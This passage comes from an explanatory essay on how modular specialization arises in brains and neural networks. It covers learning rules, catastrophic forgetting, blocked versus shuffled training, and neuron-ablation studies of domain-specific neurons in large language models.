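Δw = η · h · (t − o) · [(1 − μ) · o(1 − o) + μ]

Setting μ to 0 gives the squared error used in 1989, and setting it to 1 gives cross-entropy, now the standard choice for classification. If an output is 0.99 when it should be 0, the term in square brackets is about 0.01 with squared error and 1 with cross-entropy, so training with squared error corrects this confidently wrong output about a hundred times more slowly.

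Bullinaria used simulated evolution to set both μ and the number of hidden neurons that the two tasks shared, selecting for fast learning. On the what-where task, the evolved networks used cross-entropy and shared all their hidden neurons, whether they had 9 or 1,000. Among other pairs of tasks, one favoured sharing and another favoured separate neurons, at least in large networks.

All of these algorithms use gradients, so the simulations don't compare local learning with backpropagation. But they show that an advantage of modules under one algorithm can disappear under another, which is a reason to be careful about claiming that brains need modules to learn well.

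Limiting the number of connections had a much more consistent effect. As Bullinaria reduced the proportion of connections between hidden neurons and outputs from 100% to 50%, the number of neurons shared between tasks fell almost to zero, even on tasks that had favoured sharing. Half is the natural threshold when two tasks have the same number of outputs, because a hidden neuron that serves only one task connects to half of the outputs. Networks learned faster when they lost the connections that mixed the tasks than when they lost connections at random. The retina experiments of Clune and colleagues also suggest that limiting connections produces modules. Together, these results make scarce connections a more convincing cause of modules than the learning rule.

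### Separating the rule from the objective

Comparisons of local learning with backpropagation often change the objective as well as the learning rule, because many local rules have an unusual objective. One example is the Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. Each layer has a "goodness", typically the sum of its neurons' squared activities. In the version for classification, the network receives some images with the correct label attached and others with a wrong one. Each layer adjusts its own weights to raise its goodness for correctly labeled images and lower it for mislabeled ones, and no error signal passes between layers.

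Several groups have found sparse activity and highly specialized neurons in Forward-Forward networks, according to *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) describes a variant in which some first-layer neurons respond to particular objects, such as eggnog. Some second-layer neurons respond to things that fasten or link, such as padlocks and hooks, and some third-layer neurons respond to water in the background.

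The sparse activity in Forward-Forward networks seems to come from their objective, not from local learning. Backpropagation also produces sparse activity when it trains a network on the Forward-Forward objective, but not when it trains the network on a standard one. This may be because lowering the squared activity for wrong pairs works a little like an energy penalty. *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) found something similar with a different property. Forward-Forward networks classify slightly better when a final classifier reads their last three layers instead of only the last, and so do networks trained by backpropagation to maximize goodness.

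The objective also explains most of the difference in accuracy. In *Mono-Forward*, Gong, Li and Abdulla (2025) trained the same small network three ways on a standard set of photographs in ten categories. It reached 48.6% accuracy with Forward-Forward, 50.1% when they kept the objective but let errors pass through the whole network, and 58.4% with ordinary backpropagation. Removing the restriction to local signals therefore closed only about 15% of the gap. Neither accuracy nor sparse activity measures modularity, but these results suggest that specialized neurons in a locally trained network are weak evidence that local learning caused them. Testing whether it did would require silencing groups of neurons in two networks with the same objective, one trained locally and the other by backpropagation.

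### Larger models

Local learning rules can train more than toy classifiers. *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions* (Illing, Ventura and colleagues, 2020) used one to build hierarchical representations of images, speech and video. But the direct evidence on whether the choice of learning rule affects modularity comes from small or linear networks, and nobody has compared rules in a model near the frontier.

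*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański et al., 2025) comes closest to a larger example. It presents language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights that perform about as well as older transformers of the same size. As a model reads, it strengthens the link between two neurons when activity in one precedes activity in the other, and individual links come to track particular concepts. The network of neurons is also highly modular. But these Hebbian changes serve only as working memory for the current text, while ordinary training, for example by backpropagation, sets the permanent weights. Neuron activity is also sparse and never negative, which could encourage specialization without a local rule.

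Kosowski and colleagues argue that attention in ordinary transformers closely resembles this kind of memory. If so, frontier models may already use something like Hebbian learning as they process text, but it doesn't change their trained weights or any modules in them.

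## Experience in sequence

Any rule that changes a brain's synapses has to work on experience in the order it arrives. A child may spend an hour at the piano and then an hour in the garden, and may learn to swim years before learning to drive. Events within each period resemble one another much more than they resemble the rest of the child's life. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2023) point out in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* that tasks in nature tend to come one after another, partly because an animal cannot run and swim at the same time.

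Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, works in almost the opposite way. Developers shuffle the documents, and each update averages over a large batch of them. For example, a batch of 4 million tokens holds 4,000 passages of 1,000 tokens each, so a recipe, a proof and a football report can all influence the same small change to the weights.

This difference could matter for modularity. If brains need modules to stop today's learning from damaging last year's, shuffled training removes that need.

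### How one task erases another

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its answer is simply w. Task A requires the answer 1 and task B requires −1, so the two losses are

L_A = ½(w − 1)² and L_B = ½(w + 1)²

With a step size of 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the gap between w and the value the current task requires. After long training on A, w is 1. Fifty updates on B then bring it to −0.99, erasing what it learned from A. This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old ability when a network learns a new one. It happens because the gradient for B contains no information about A.

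Using separate units for tasks A and B would prevent training on B from overwriting what the network learned on A. The update to a unit's outgoing weights is proportional to the unit's activity, so training on B does not change the outgoing weights of a unit that is active only during A.

But mixing the tasks can also prevent forgetting, without fully separate units. If the network receives a signal c that is 0 during A and 1 during B, and its answer is w + vc, then w = 1 and v = −2 solve both tasks. Training that alternates between A and B finds this solution, in which both tasks use w. Training on A and then B does not, because training on B lowers w and v equally, w from 1 to 0 and v from 0 to −1. The answer for A is then 0 instead of 1. So separating the tasks has a benefit for a network trained in sequence that it doesn't have for one trained on a mixture, although that benefit doesn't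 by itself lead gradient descent to separate them.

### Two rules for planting trees

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, compared people and networks on two conflicting rules. About 200 adults saw pictures of trees and decided whether to plant each one in a "north" or a "south" garden. In one garden, a tree's success depended on how leafy it was, and in the other on how many branches it had. Participants had to work out these rules from the points they won or lost over 400 training trials, 200 for each garden.

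One group did all 200 trials for one garden and then all 200 for the other. A second group switched gardens every 20 trials, a third switched every 2, and a fourth saw the gardens in random order. Everyone then took the same test, with new trees, gardens in random order and no feedback.

The group with the longest blocks did best. It beat the random-order group by about half a standard deviation (t(93) = 2.32, p = 0.022, d = 0.47), and it also did better on trials where the garden had just changed, although it had practised only one such change. It beat the group that switched every two trials by a larger margin (d = 0.80).

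The errors suggest why. People trained in random order were more likely to use one compromise rule in both gardens, roughly "plant trees that are leafy and branchy". With five levels of each feature, that rule gives the right answer for 80% of the trees in each garden, if one guesses on ties and leaves out trees whose relevant feature is at its middle level. After blocked training, people came closer to using a separate rule for each garden.

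Standard image networks showed the reverse. They quickly mastered both gardens when trained on a random mixture, but when trained in blocks, they fell to chance on the old garden after each switch. The early layers still reflected the pictures themselves, while the deeper layers reorganized around the current rule.

Training in long blocks does not always make people more accurate. When Flesch and colleagues rotated the rules by 45 degrees, so that each depended on a combination of leaves and branches that is hard to put into words, the four groups were equally accurate. People trained in long blocks still separated the two rules better, but they also made more random errors. In other experiments, people learned sports, languages and mathematical concepts better with mixed practice. Blocks seem to help most when the tasks conflict and each has a simple rule.

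Prior knowledge also matters. People who had arranged the trees by leafiness and branchiness before training benefited more from blocks. The researchers gave a network a similar advantage. They trained another network to compress and reconstruct pictures of trees without any gardens, then used its description of each tree as the input. This reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it. A language model learning a new task after pretraining is somewhat similar, since it already has useful descriptions of most inputs it will receive.

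### A network that prefers blocks

In a later paper, *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023) changed a network until it behaved like the human participants. They simplified the pictures to blurred spots. One task depended on a spot's horizontal position and the other on its vertical position. The network had 100 hidden units, which could not output negative values, and two extra inputs that indicated the current task.

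The first change made these task signals "sluggish", so that each carried over part of its value from earlier trials:

s_t = (1 − α) · x_t + α · s_{t−1}

Here x_t is the true signal on trial t, and α sets how much carries over. Suppose α is 0.8 and the task changes after a long block. On the first new trial, the signal for the new task is only 0.2 and the signal for the old one is still 0.8. By the tenth trial, the new signal has reached 0.89, so a single switch does little harm. If the task changes at random from trial to trial, however, both signals are usually at intermediate values. They don't reliably indicate the current task, and the network learns the compromise rule.

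Sluggish signals explain why mixing could hurt, but they don't prevent forgetting. For that, the researchers followed every gradient update with a Hebbian one,

Δw = η · y · (x − y · w)

where x is an input to a hidden unit, w is the weight on it and y is the unit's activity before negative values become zero. The subtracted term keeps the weights from growing without limit. This rule makes a unit's weights line up with whatever varies most across its inputs, which in this experiment was the task signal. The weights from the two task signals therefore took opposite signs, so one task pushed the unit up and the other pushed it below zero, where it fell silent. A silent unit's weights receive no gradient, and what it has learned is safe until its own task returns. Neuroscientists call this kind of control gating.

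With both changes, the network did better after blocked than after mixed training (t(98) = 5.71, p < 0.0001), and its errors resembled people's. The share of hidden units that specialized in one task also reversed:

| Network | Specialized units after mixed training | Specialized units after blocked training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 20% | none |
| Sluggish signals and Hebbian gating | under 1% | 41% |

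Experience in sequence affects specialization differently depending on the network. It removed specialized units in an ordinary network but produced many in a network with a suitable way of switching units off.

The researchers built the second network to match the human data, so its success shows that these mechanisms could explain the data but doesn't show that brains use them. The network also forgot more as blocks grew longer, and the researchers had to balance the two kinds of update carefully. If the task signal was not the largest source of variation in the input, they had to apply the Hebbian rule to the task signals alone. In earlier work by others, gating was not enough to prevent forgetting once the number of tasks grew.

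Some recordings from animals fit the idea. A review by Flesch and colleagues describes monkeys that learned to sort the same pictures in two ways. In the prefrontal cortex, which helps control behaviour, 29% of neurons were active during only one way of sorting and 2% during both. Scans of people doing the tree task are harder to interpret. They suggest that the brain represents the two rules along independent directions of activity, but because of rotational symmetry, neurons with mixed selectivity can also produce such directions.

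### Modules that protect what they know

*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) tests more directly whether modules reduce forgetting. The researchers evolved small networks that also learned during their lifetimes. Each network lived through three years of alternating summers and winters, with five days per season. Each season had its own four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous. The poisonous foods changed from one lifetime to the next, so a network had to learn which they were by eating rather than by inheritance. A network that still remembered the previous summer's poisons when summer returned had an advantage.

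In 100 of the 200 runs, selection also favoured networks with fewer connections. These networks scored 0.94 at the end, compared with 0.78 for those selected on performance alone. A perfect score is 1, and eating everything gives 0.5. The networks selected for fewer connections also learned new foods faster and forgot a smaller share of what they had known.

To check that memory was responsible, the researchers scrambled everything the networks had learned at each change of season. Networks with and without the penalty then both evolved to score 0.91, so the penalty no longer helped, as one would expect if its benefit came from remembering. Networks without the penalty did better when they forgot everything, so their old learning must have been interfering with the new.

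It is less certain how much of this is due to modularity. The penalty cut the median number of connections from 82 to 35.5, and Ellefsen and colleagues accept that having few connections might itself reduce forgetting. The most visible module handled reward and punishment rather than summer or winter foods, and it appeared in 31% of networks with the penalty and 4% of those without it. Summer and winter foods also arrived through different inputs, which made the two skills unusually easy to separate. Networks without neurons that could turn learning up or down in particular connections learned poorly, with or without the penalty.

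The networks without the penalty may be the most informative for the argument about brains and AI. They were exposed to the same seasons, and selection rewarded them for remembering, but their median Q was only 0.20. Experience in sequence made modules useful, but evolution apparently produced them reliably only when connections were penalized.

Keeping tasks apart can also slow learning. Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling shared versus context-specific information in a neural network model*, trained three systems on four curves, one curve at a time. All four curves had a component in common. An ordinary network forgot the earlier curves badly. A system that added a new network for each curve forgot nothing, but it learned every curve from scratch. The third system used one network and gave it a different random signal for each curve. It forgot a little but learned later curves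 faster, because it could reuse the common component. Most real tasks share something, as learning Norwegian and learning Swedish do, so a brain that put every task in its own module would fail to reuse much of what it had learned.

### Goals that change piece by piece

Sequence can also act on a species instead of an individual. In the simulations, switching between goals made of the same subproblems, which Kashtan and Alon called modularly varying goals, produced modular networks. If the goal alternates between "A and B" and "A or B", a network with one part for A and another for B has to change only the part that combines them. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. According to the review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012),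 random changes of goal did not produce modules, and modularity declined once the goals stopped varying. Ellefsen and colleagues add that the effect appears only at some rates of switching and in some types of network, and that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way. Given these limits and the failed replication attempt in 2022, varying goals are a possible but unreliable cause of modules. Shuffled pretraining offers little such variation anyway, since the average over a large batch stays much the same from one update to the next.

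### Twenty tasks, together or in turn

Networks can specialize without learning tasks in sequence. In experiments published in 2019, recurrent networks with 256 units learned 20 tasks mixed together. The tasks, such as remembering a direction or pointing away from a stimulus, were modelled on animal experiments. The units formed about 15 groups, each important for a different subset of tasks. Silencing one group mainly impaired the tasks that required a response in the direction opposite the stimulus.

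The groups corresponded to components of tasks more than to whole tasks. For example, one group served tasks that involved remembering the strength of a stimulus as well as tasks that involved comparing two stimuli. Later work supports this. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* found that networks have building blocks specialized for functions such as memory and categorization, and reuse them across tasks. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* reports that the prefrontal cortex likewise uses the same patterns of activity in several tasks.

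Mixed training did not always produce groups. Across 256 networks with different designs, the activation function mattered most. More than 80% of networks whose units had no upper limit on their activity formed more than five groups. About 80% of networks whose units' activity levelled off formed only two, the lowest number the method allowed. Some of the units that levelled off also could not output negative values, so preventing negative output was not enough to produce groups here. Penalties on activity or weights made less difference. The researchers could not explain why the activation function mattered so much.

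They then trained networks on a shorter series of tasks in turn, using a method that resists changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. For each unit they measured how much its activity varied with the stimulus in each of two tasks, V_A and V_B, and calculated

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

This value is near 1 for a unit that matters only in task A, near −1 for one that matters only in task B, and near 0 for one used equally in both. The two tasks showed the same stimuli but required the network to judge them by different features. After mixed training, the units fell into three clear groups, one for each task and one for both. In the networks that protected their old weights, most units had values in the middle of the range, and few served only one task.

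Networks that learned in sequence with their important old weights protected were less specialized, and the protection probably caused this mixing. Networks that went through the same sequence without protection had a markedly different distribution, and all the networks learned these two tasks together, after the others. A network that can't change its important old weights has to build new abilities out of whatever is left, and often has to reuse units that already do something else. Networks in which only some connections could change showed the same mixing.

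In recordings from monkeys doing similar tasks, most neurons were involved in both tasks, as in the protected networks. This conflicts with the finding from the monkeys that sorted pictures, whose neurons were mostly involved in only one sorting scheme. The researchers suggest that brains acquire specialized circuits through evolution and development, for computations they use repeatedly, and that adults learn new tasks using neurons involved in more than one task. If they are right, learning tasks one after another in adulthood does not create the brain's large modules.

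Units can specialize without having separate wiring. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) found that networks trained on tasks with separable parts developed modular connections when the noise in their neurons increased with activity, but not when there was no noise or when it was equally strong at all levels of activity. Noise that increases with activity is another feature of brains that a standard transformer lacks.

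### Does the brain shuffle its own experience?

Learning from life may be more like training on a shuffled data set than it appears. According to complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus quickly stores new experiences and later replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly. Replay can mix a day at the piano with memories of the garden, so the cortex receives something closer to a shuffled batch. Rodents and people both replay sequences of experience in rapid bursts. Replay also works in artificial networks. Their designers stored past moments of play and trained the networks on them again in mixed order, and the networks learned to play dozens of Atari games better than an expert human.

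If the brain prevents interference between successive tasks mainly through replay, the need to avoid that interference is a weaker explanation for its modules, and shuffled pretraining is a less important difference between brains and transformers. The networks trained jointly on 20 tasks would then be a reasonable model of the cortex in this respect, and they did specialize.

However, replay is unlikely to mix everything evenly. Brains replay rewarding events more than others, and if replay fully shuffled people's experience, the order of the gardens should not have mattered. Teachers and animal trainers also rely on order. Schools teach French and Spanish in separate lessons, and pigeons learn the concept of "same" more easily from a small set of examples that gradually grows than from random ones.

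Brains may have other ways to avoid forgetting. When mice learn to run forwards and then backwards, new connection sites form on different branches of their neurons for each skill, and many last for the rest of the animal's life. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) reproduces people's performance on the tree task with a model that stores individual episodes along with their context and retrieves the ones that match the current situation. Retrieving episodes by context could keep two rules from interfering without giving either rule its own neurons.

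These mechanisms affect modularity differently. Gating produces specialized units, protecting old weights tends to produce units that several tasks share, and replay makes learning tasks in sequence more like learning them together. People remember old skills while they learn new ones, but we can't tell from this which mechanism is responsible, so it is weak evidence that the skills occupy separate parts of the brain.

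### How shuffled is frontier training?

Frontier models are trained in stages that use different data and even different losses. Published training recipes often begin with broad web text and later raise the share of mathematics, code and carefully selected documents. After this pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems.

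These stages still mix subjects much more than a person's experience does. If the share of mathematics rises from 10% to 30%, the other 70% of each batch can still cover every other subject, whereas a person who spends an afternoon on mathematics does no cooking in that time. Reinforcement learning can be narrower, particularly when a developer trains on one kind of problem at a time, but many developers combine several kinds.

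Forgetting remains a practical problem in the later stages of training, and developers can limit it in several ways. They can mix in some of the earlier data, which is a form of replay, or update the weights in smaller steps. They can also freeze the original weights and train only a small added set. This creates a separate part for the new task, though the designer chose the division. Some developers train separate specialist models and then teach a single model to imitate all of them, so that it learns the tasks mixed together.

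Late training stages could still affect specialization, but the experiments give little reason to expect them to create it. Training the spot-classifying network on one task at a time with ordinary gradient descent left it with no specialized units. An early stage may matter more. In the *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, experts that specialized during a short first stage largely kept their roles through much longer training on unsorted examples. However, that model was built with separate experts, and its designers had labelled the data.

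Continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps changing its weights as it works, would be closer to human experience. Chatbot memory features typically save notes and insert them into later prompts without changing the weights. Frontier developers publish too little to establish whether any current system updates its weights during use. If such systems become common, how they avoid forgetting will affect how modular they become. A method that switches units on and off by task would be more likely to create modules than one that rehearses old data.

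### Order within a prompt

A transformer already learns from experience in sequence when it reads a prompt. If the prompt contains a few examples of an unfamiliar task, the model can often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning.

In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) found that the order of examples affects the two kinds of learning in opposite ways. Their networks learned to sort items that varied along two dimensions, with eight levels each. The networks were given 32 of the 64 items, either in blocks of one category at a time or in random order, and had to classify the rest. A network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with random order, because with blocks it forgot the first category while learning the second. Another network had practised on many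 such problems and could solve new ones from examples in its input. With its weights frozen, it did better with blocks, provided that a single dimension determined the category.

That preference for blocks was not inevitable, because the practice problems had also come in blocks. But Russin and colleagues also tested existing language models on a task in which an animal's colour gives one coordinate of a location and its species gives the other. After seeing 9 of the 25 combinations, 47 of the 58 people who saw related examples together could work out the rest, compared with 36 of the 60 who saw them in random order. The language models also did better with blocks when they learned from the prompt.

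When a network could use both kinds of learning, problems with a simple rule hardly changed its weights. It inferred the rule from recent examples and made few errors, so the gradients were small. On problems without a simple rule, it made more errors, its weights changed more, and it learned better from random order than from blocks. People also learn better from blocks when categories follow a simple rule (d = 0.47) and from random order when they don't (d = 0.33).

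Russin and colleagues compare in-context learning to working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time. If the comparison is right, people may have done better when the gardens came in blocks because it is easier to work out one rule at a time, rather than because blocks led their synapses to form separate modules. Transformers also have this kind of sequential experience, because pretraining shuffles only whole documents, and the sentences within a document usually stay on one subject.

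## Specialization in networks that lack the constraints

If specialization depended on one of the brain's constraints, networks trained without that constraint should fail to specialize. Standard networks can test this because they lack nearly all of the constraints. Their neurons have no positions, training does not penalize activity, no genome assigns roles, and the tasks come mixed together. The only exception is weight decay, which weakly resembles a connection cost. The small recurrent networks that learned 20 tasks together formed specialized groups under roughly these conditions, but their tasks were very simple.

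### Faces and objects in one network

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) tested whether the brain handles faces separately because this is a good way to recognize both faces and other things. They trained some image networks to name objects, some to identify people from their faces, and some to do both. Networks trained on objects did poorly on faces and vice versa, so the two tasks evidently need different features.

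The networks trained on both tasks did well at both. Their design set no units aside for faces, but the later layers still separated the two tasks. When the researchers silenced the units that mattered most for faces, face recognition suffered much more than object recognition, and silencing the most important object units had the opposite effect. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* explains that the early steps relied on general visual machinery, as they do in the brain, and that only the final steps used components dedicated to faces.

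Not every pair of tasks divides a network this clearly. Dobs reports that networks trained on objects together with food or cars, for which the brain seemed to have no special region, separated the two tasks less. This is a useful control because any network trained on two tasks might split to some extent. Plausibly, the features useful for recognizing objects in general also work fairly well for cars, so separate units would help less.

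Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the brain has a separate face system because "that is what an optimized solution looks like". The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that optimization can find this solution without being pushed towards it. The researchers also chose the two tasks, so the training data already distinguished faces from objects. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* avoids this problem by using a network that received no category labels and learned only to tell each view of an image from every other view. The network still developed units selective for faces and for scenes, and silencing different sets of selective units impaired the recognition of different things.

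The silencing matters because selective responses alone are easy to find. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) compared responses to faces with responses to 15 other classes of image, and found face-selective units in a network whose weights they had randomly shuffled. Such a network cannot recognize anybody, so its selective units are not a face module in any useful sense.

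### Four kinds of thinking in six language models

Language models are closer to the systems that concern AI safety. In August 2026, Pengrui Han, Jacob Andreas, Evelina Fedorenko and Andrea Gregor de Varda reported the largest test so far in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave 46 tasks to six open-weight models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and grouped the tasks by the human brain network that probably handles them.

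Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands". Twenty tested formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and computer code, which corresponds to the brain's multiple-demand system. Nine tested knowledge of the physical world, such as whether a rubber duck floats. The last nine tested understanding of other people, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

Every problem had a nearly identical twin with a different answer. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", while "The key on the table" calls for "is". The researchers used these pairs in a method called attribution patching, which gives each feed-forward neuron i the score

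sᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) · ∂M/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activity on the original problem, zᵢ′ is its activity on the twin, and M measures how strongly the model's output favors the original's answer over the twin's. The score estimates how much M would fall if the neuron alone took its value on the twin. If a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit of activity raises M by 0.2 in favor of "are", its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that detects the plural but doesn't influence the verb scores zero.

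Testing every neuron directly would take more than a million runs for each problem, but attribution patching needs only a few because one gradient calculation covers all the neurons. It approximates each neuron's influence as linear, which is less accurate for large changes.

The method also misses any neuron that is equally active on both twins, even if the model needs it for the task, such as a neuron that helps detect that the input is a question. The scores therefore pick out neurons that carry the information on which the answer depends. They are less suited to finding neurons that many tasks share, so two tasks with low overlap may still share some processing.

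### How much the domains share

For each task, Han, Andreas and colleagues took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They compared the sets A and B for two tasks using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. To test what the neurons do, the researchers changed the activity of one task's top neurons while the model worked on another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not.

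| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on the same domain | Points lost on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

All six models showed the pattern, and pairs of tasks that overlapped heavily in one model tended to do so in the others. The researchers also sorted the tasks into four clusters using only the overlaps, and the clusters matched the four domains well (0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). Neurons for all four domains lay mostly in the same middle and late layers. Language neurons were also common in early layers, which would be expected if the model has to parse a sentence before reasoning about it.

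Tasks from different domains overlap much less than tasks from the same domain, but still far more than random sets would, so the domains are far from separate. Two random sets that each contain 0.1% of a model's neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05%, and tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much. In the smallest model, which has about 1.3 million neurons, each task has 1,311 top neurons. Two random sets of that size would share one or two neurons, while two tasks from different domains typically share about 80 and two from the same domain about 260. Even within a domain, two tasks have only about a fifth of their top neurons in common, so much of the specialization is for something narrower than language or social reasoning.

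The choice of 0.1% matters too. When Han, Andreas and colleagues varied the cutoff, the domains looked less distinct as they included more neurons:

| Share of neurons included | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Some of this decline is due to set size, since larger sets overlap more even when chosen at random. But two random sets that each contain 5% of the neurons would have an overlap of only about 2.6%, so the larger sets evidently contain many neurons that serve several domains. Specialization seems strongest among the few neurons with the most influence on an answer.

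### How much damage the ablations do

The main experiment, which produced the fall of 25.9 points, gave each neuron the value it would have had on the problem's twin. The fall may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if someone removed these neurons. For a question about a person who won a competition, the neurons were given the values they would have had if the person had lost, which pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. This method tests whether a neuron carries the relevant information, and it avoids giving neurons values they would never normally have.

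Removal is closer to setting each neuron to zero or to its average activity. Han, Andreas and colleagues tried both in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B. The losses were still larger within each domain than outside it, but they were much smaller overall:

| Domain | Points lost with the twin's values | Points lost with average values | Points lost with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
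| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Setting a social task's top neurons to zero left the model nearly as good at other social tasks. Ablating more neurons does more damage, but less selectively. When neurons were set to the twin's values instead of zero, ablating 5% of them rather than 0.1% raised the loss within domains from 18.3 to 43.0 points and the loss outside them from about 2 to nearly 17. This is a fairly poor tradeoff for a safety team that wants to delete one ability and keep the rest.

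The evidence for specialization is consistently weakest for social reasoning. Across all six models, the difference between losses inside and outside the domain was statistically significant for the other three domains but not for social tasks (p = 0.074 or 0.146, depending on the direction of the comparison). This weakens the safety argument, because deception draws on reasoning about what other people believe.

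Researchers illustrated a double dissociation by asking a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set 5% of its neurons to zero, choosing those involved in language, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they instead set the physical reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote correct English but drew wrong conclusions.

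### Controls for vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, and a model might group them for that reason alone. The social tasks mention people and feelings, for instance, while the physical ones mention objects and materials. Han, Andreas and colleagues checked this by running the same analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights that captures word meanings but can't do most of the tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning. Its overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.57.

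This evidence is helpful but not decisive. GPT-2 did worse than guessing on the reasoning tasks because it usually gave the same answer to a problem and its twin. Attribution patching looks for neurons that make the two answers differ, and GPT-2 may have had few of them. That could be why the three kinds of reasoning did not separate in GPT-2, whatever the reason they separated in the larger models.

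A second control sorted the tasks by how similar their prompts were in meaning. The best of four similarity measures recovered the domains with a score of 0.39, about half the score for shared neurons. Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after the researchers controlled for any one of the measures, but the effect was much smaller with the measure that compares whole sentences (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the three based on individual words or tokens (0.38 to 0.47). Similar meaning therefore probably explains a good part of the grouping, but not all of it.

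Answers within a domain can be similar, as well as prompts. The researchers scored neurons at the last token before the answer, where some neurons may simply promote numbers or emotion words. Most of the arithmetic tasks have a number as the answer, and all three emotion tasks have an emotion. But the formal domain also includes tasks with answers such as "Yes" or "apple", so shared answers can't easily explain the whole pattern.

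### Studies that found less separation

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) asked a similar question about five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Their five "formal" tasks tested the form of language, such as verb agreement, and their "functional" tasks tested uses of language, such as tracking which object is in which box or naming a country's capital.

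For each task they looked for a circuit, here a set of connections among attention heads and feed-forward layers. They tested a circuit by giving everything outside it the activity from a corrupted version of the problem, and measured its faithfulness as

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

where m is the performance of the full model, m₀ is its performance on the corrupted problem, and m_C is the performance of the circuit. Suppose the full model prefers "are" to "is" by 0.9, and the corrupted problem reverses this to −0.9. A circuit that prefers "are" by 0.63 has a faithfulness of 1.53/1.8, or 85%, which was the level Hanna and colleagues required.

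The circuits overlapped little, with a median of 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. This is weak evidence for a language module, because tasks that rely on the same module should share much more with one another than with other tasks. Only closely related tasks overlapped heavily, such as naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country (0.43). All the circuits included every feed-forward layer, which Hanna and colleagues call a "backbone". They consider it the main source of the overlap, though not the only one. When they excluded the connections that all the circuits shared, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell from 0.11 to 0.10.

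Their other test gave a more favourable result. They ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two kinds, depending on the direction. All of these values are low, but this time the formal tasks formed a cluster of their own. The two tests can give different results because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits that share only a tenth of their connections may still each do part of the other's task if the shared connections are the most important ones.

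In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain scanning. They showed models 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonsense words, then selected the units whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences. Silencing the top 1% of units in ten models severely impaired their language. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one model produced "foxfool foolfool", but it gave the usual ending when the researchers instead silenced an equal number of random units. Using similar tests, they found units specialized for hard reasoning in only three of the ten models, and units specialized for reasoning about other minds in four.

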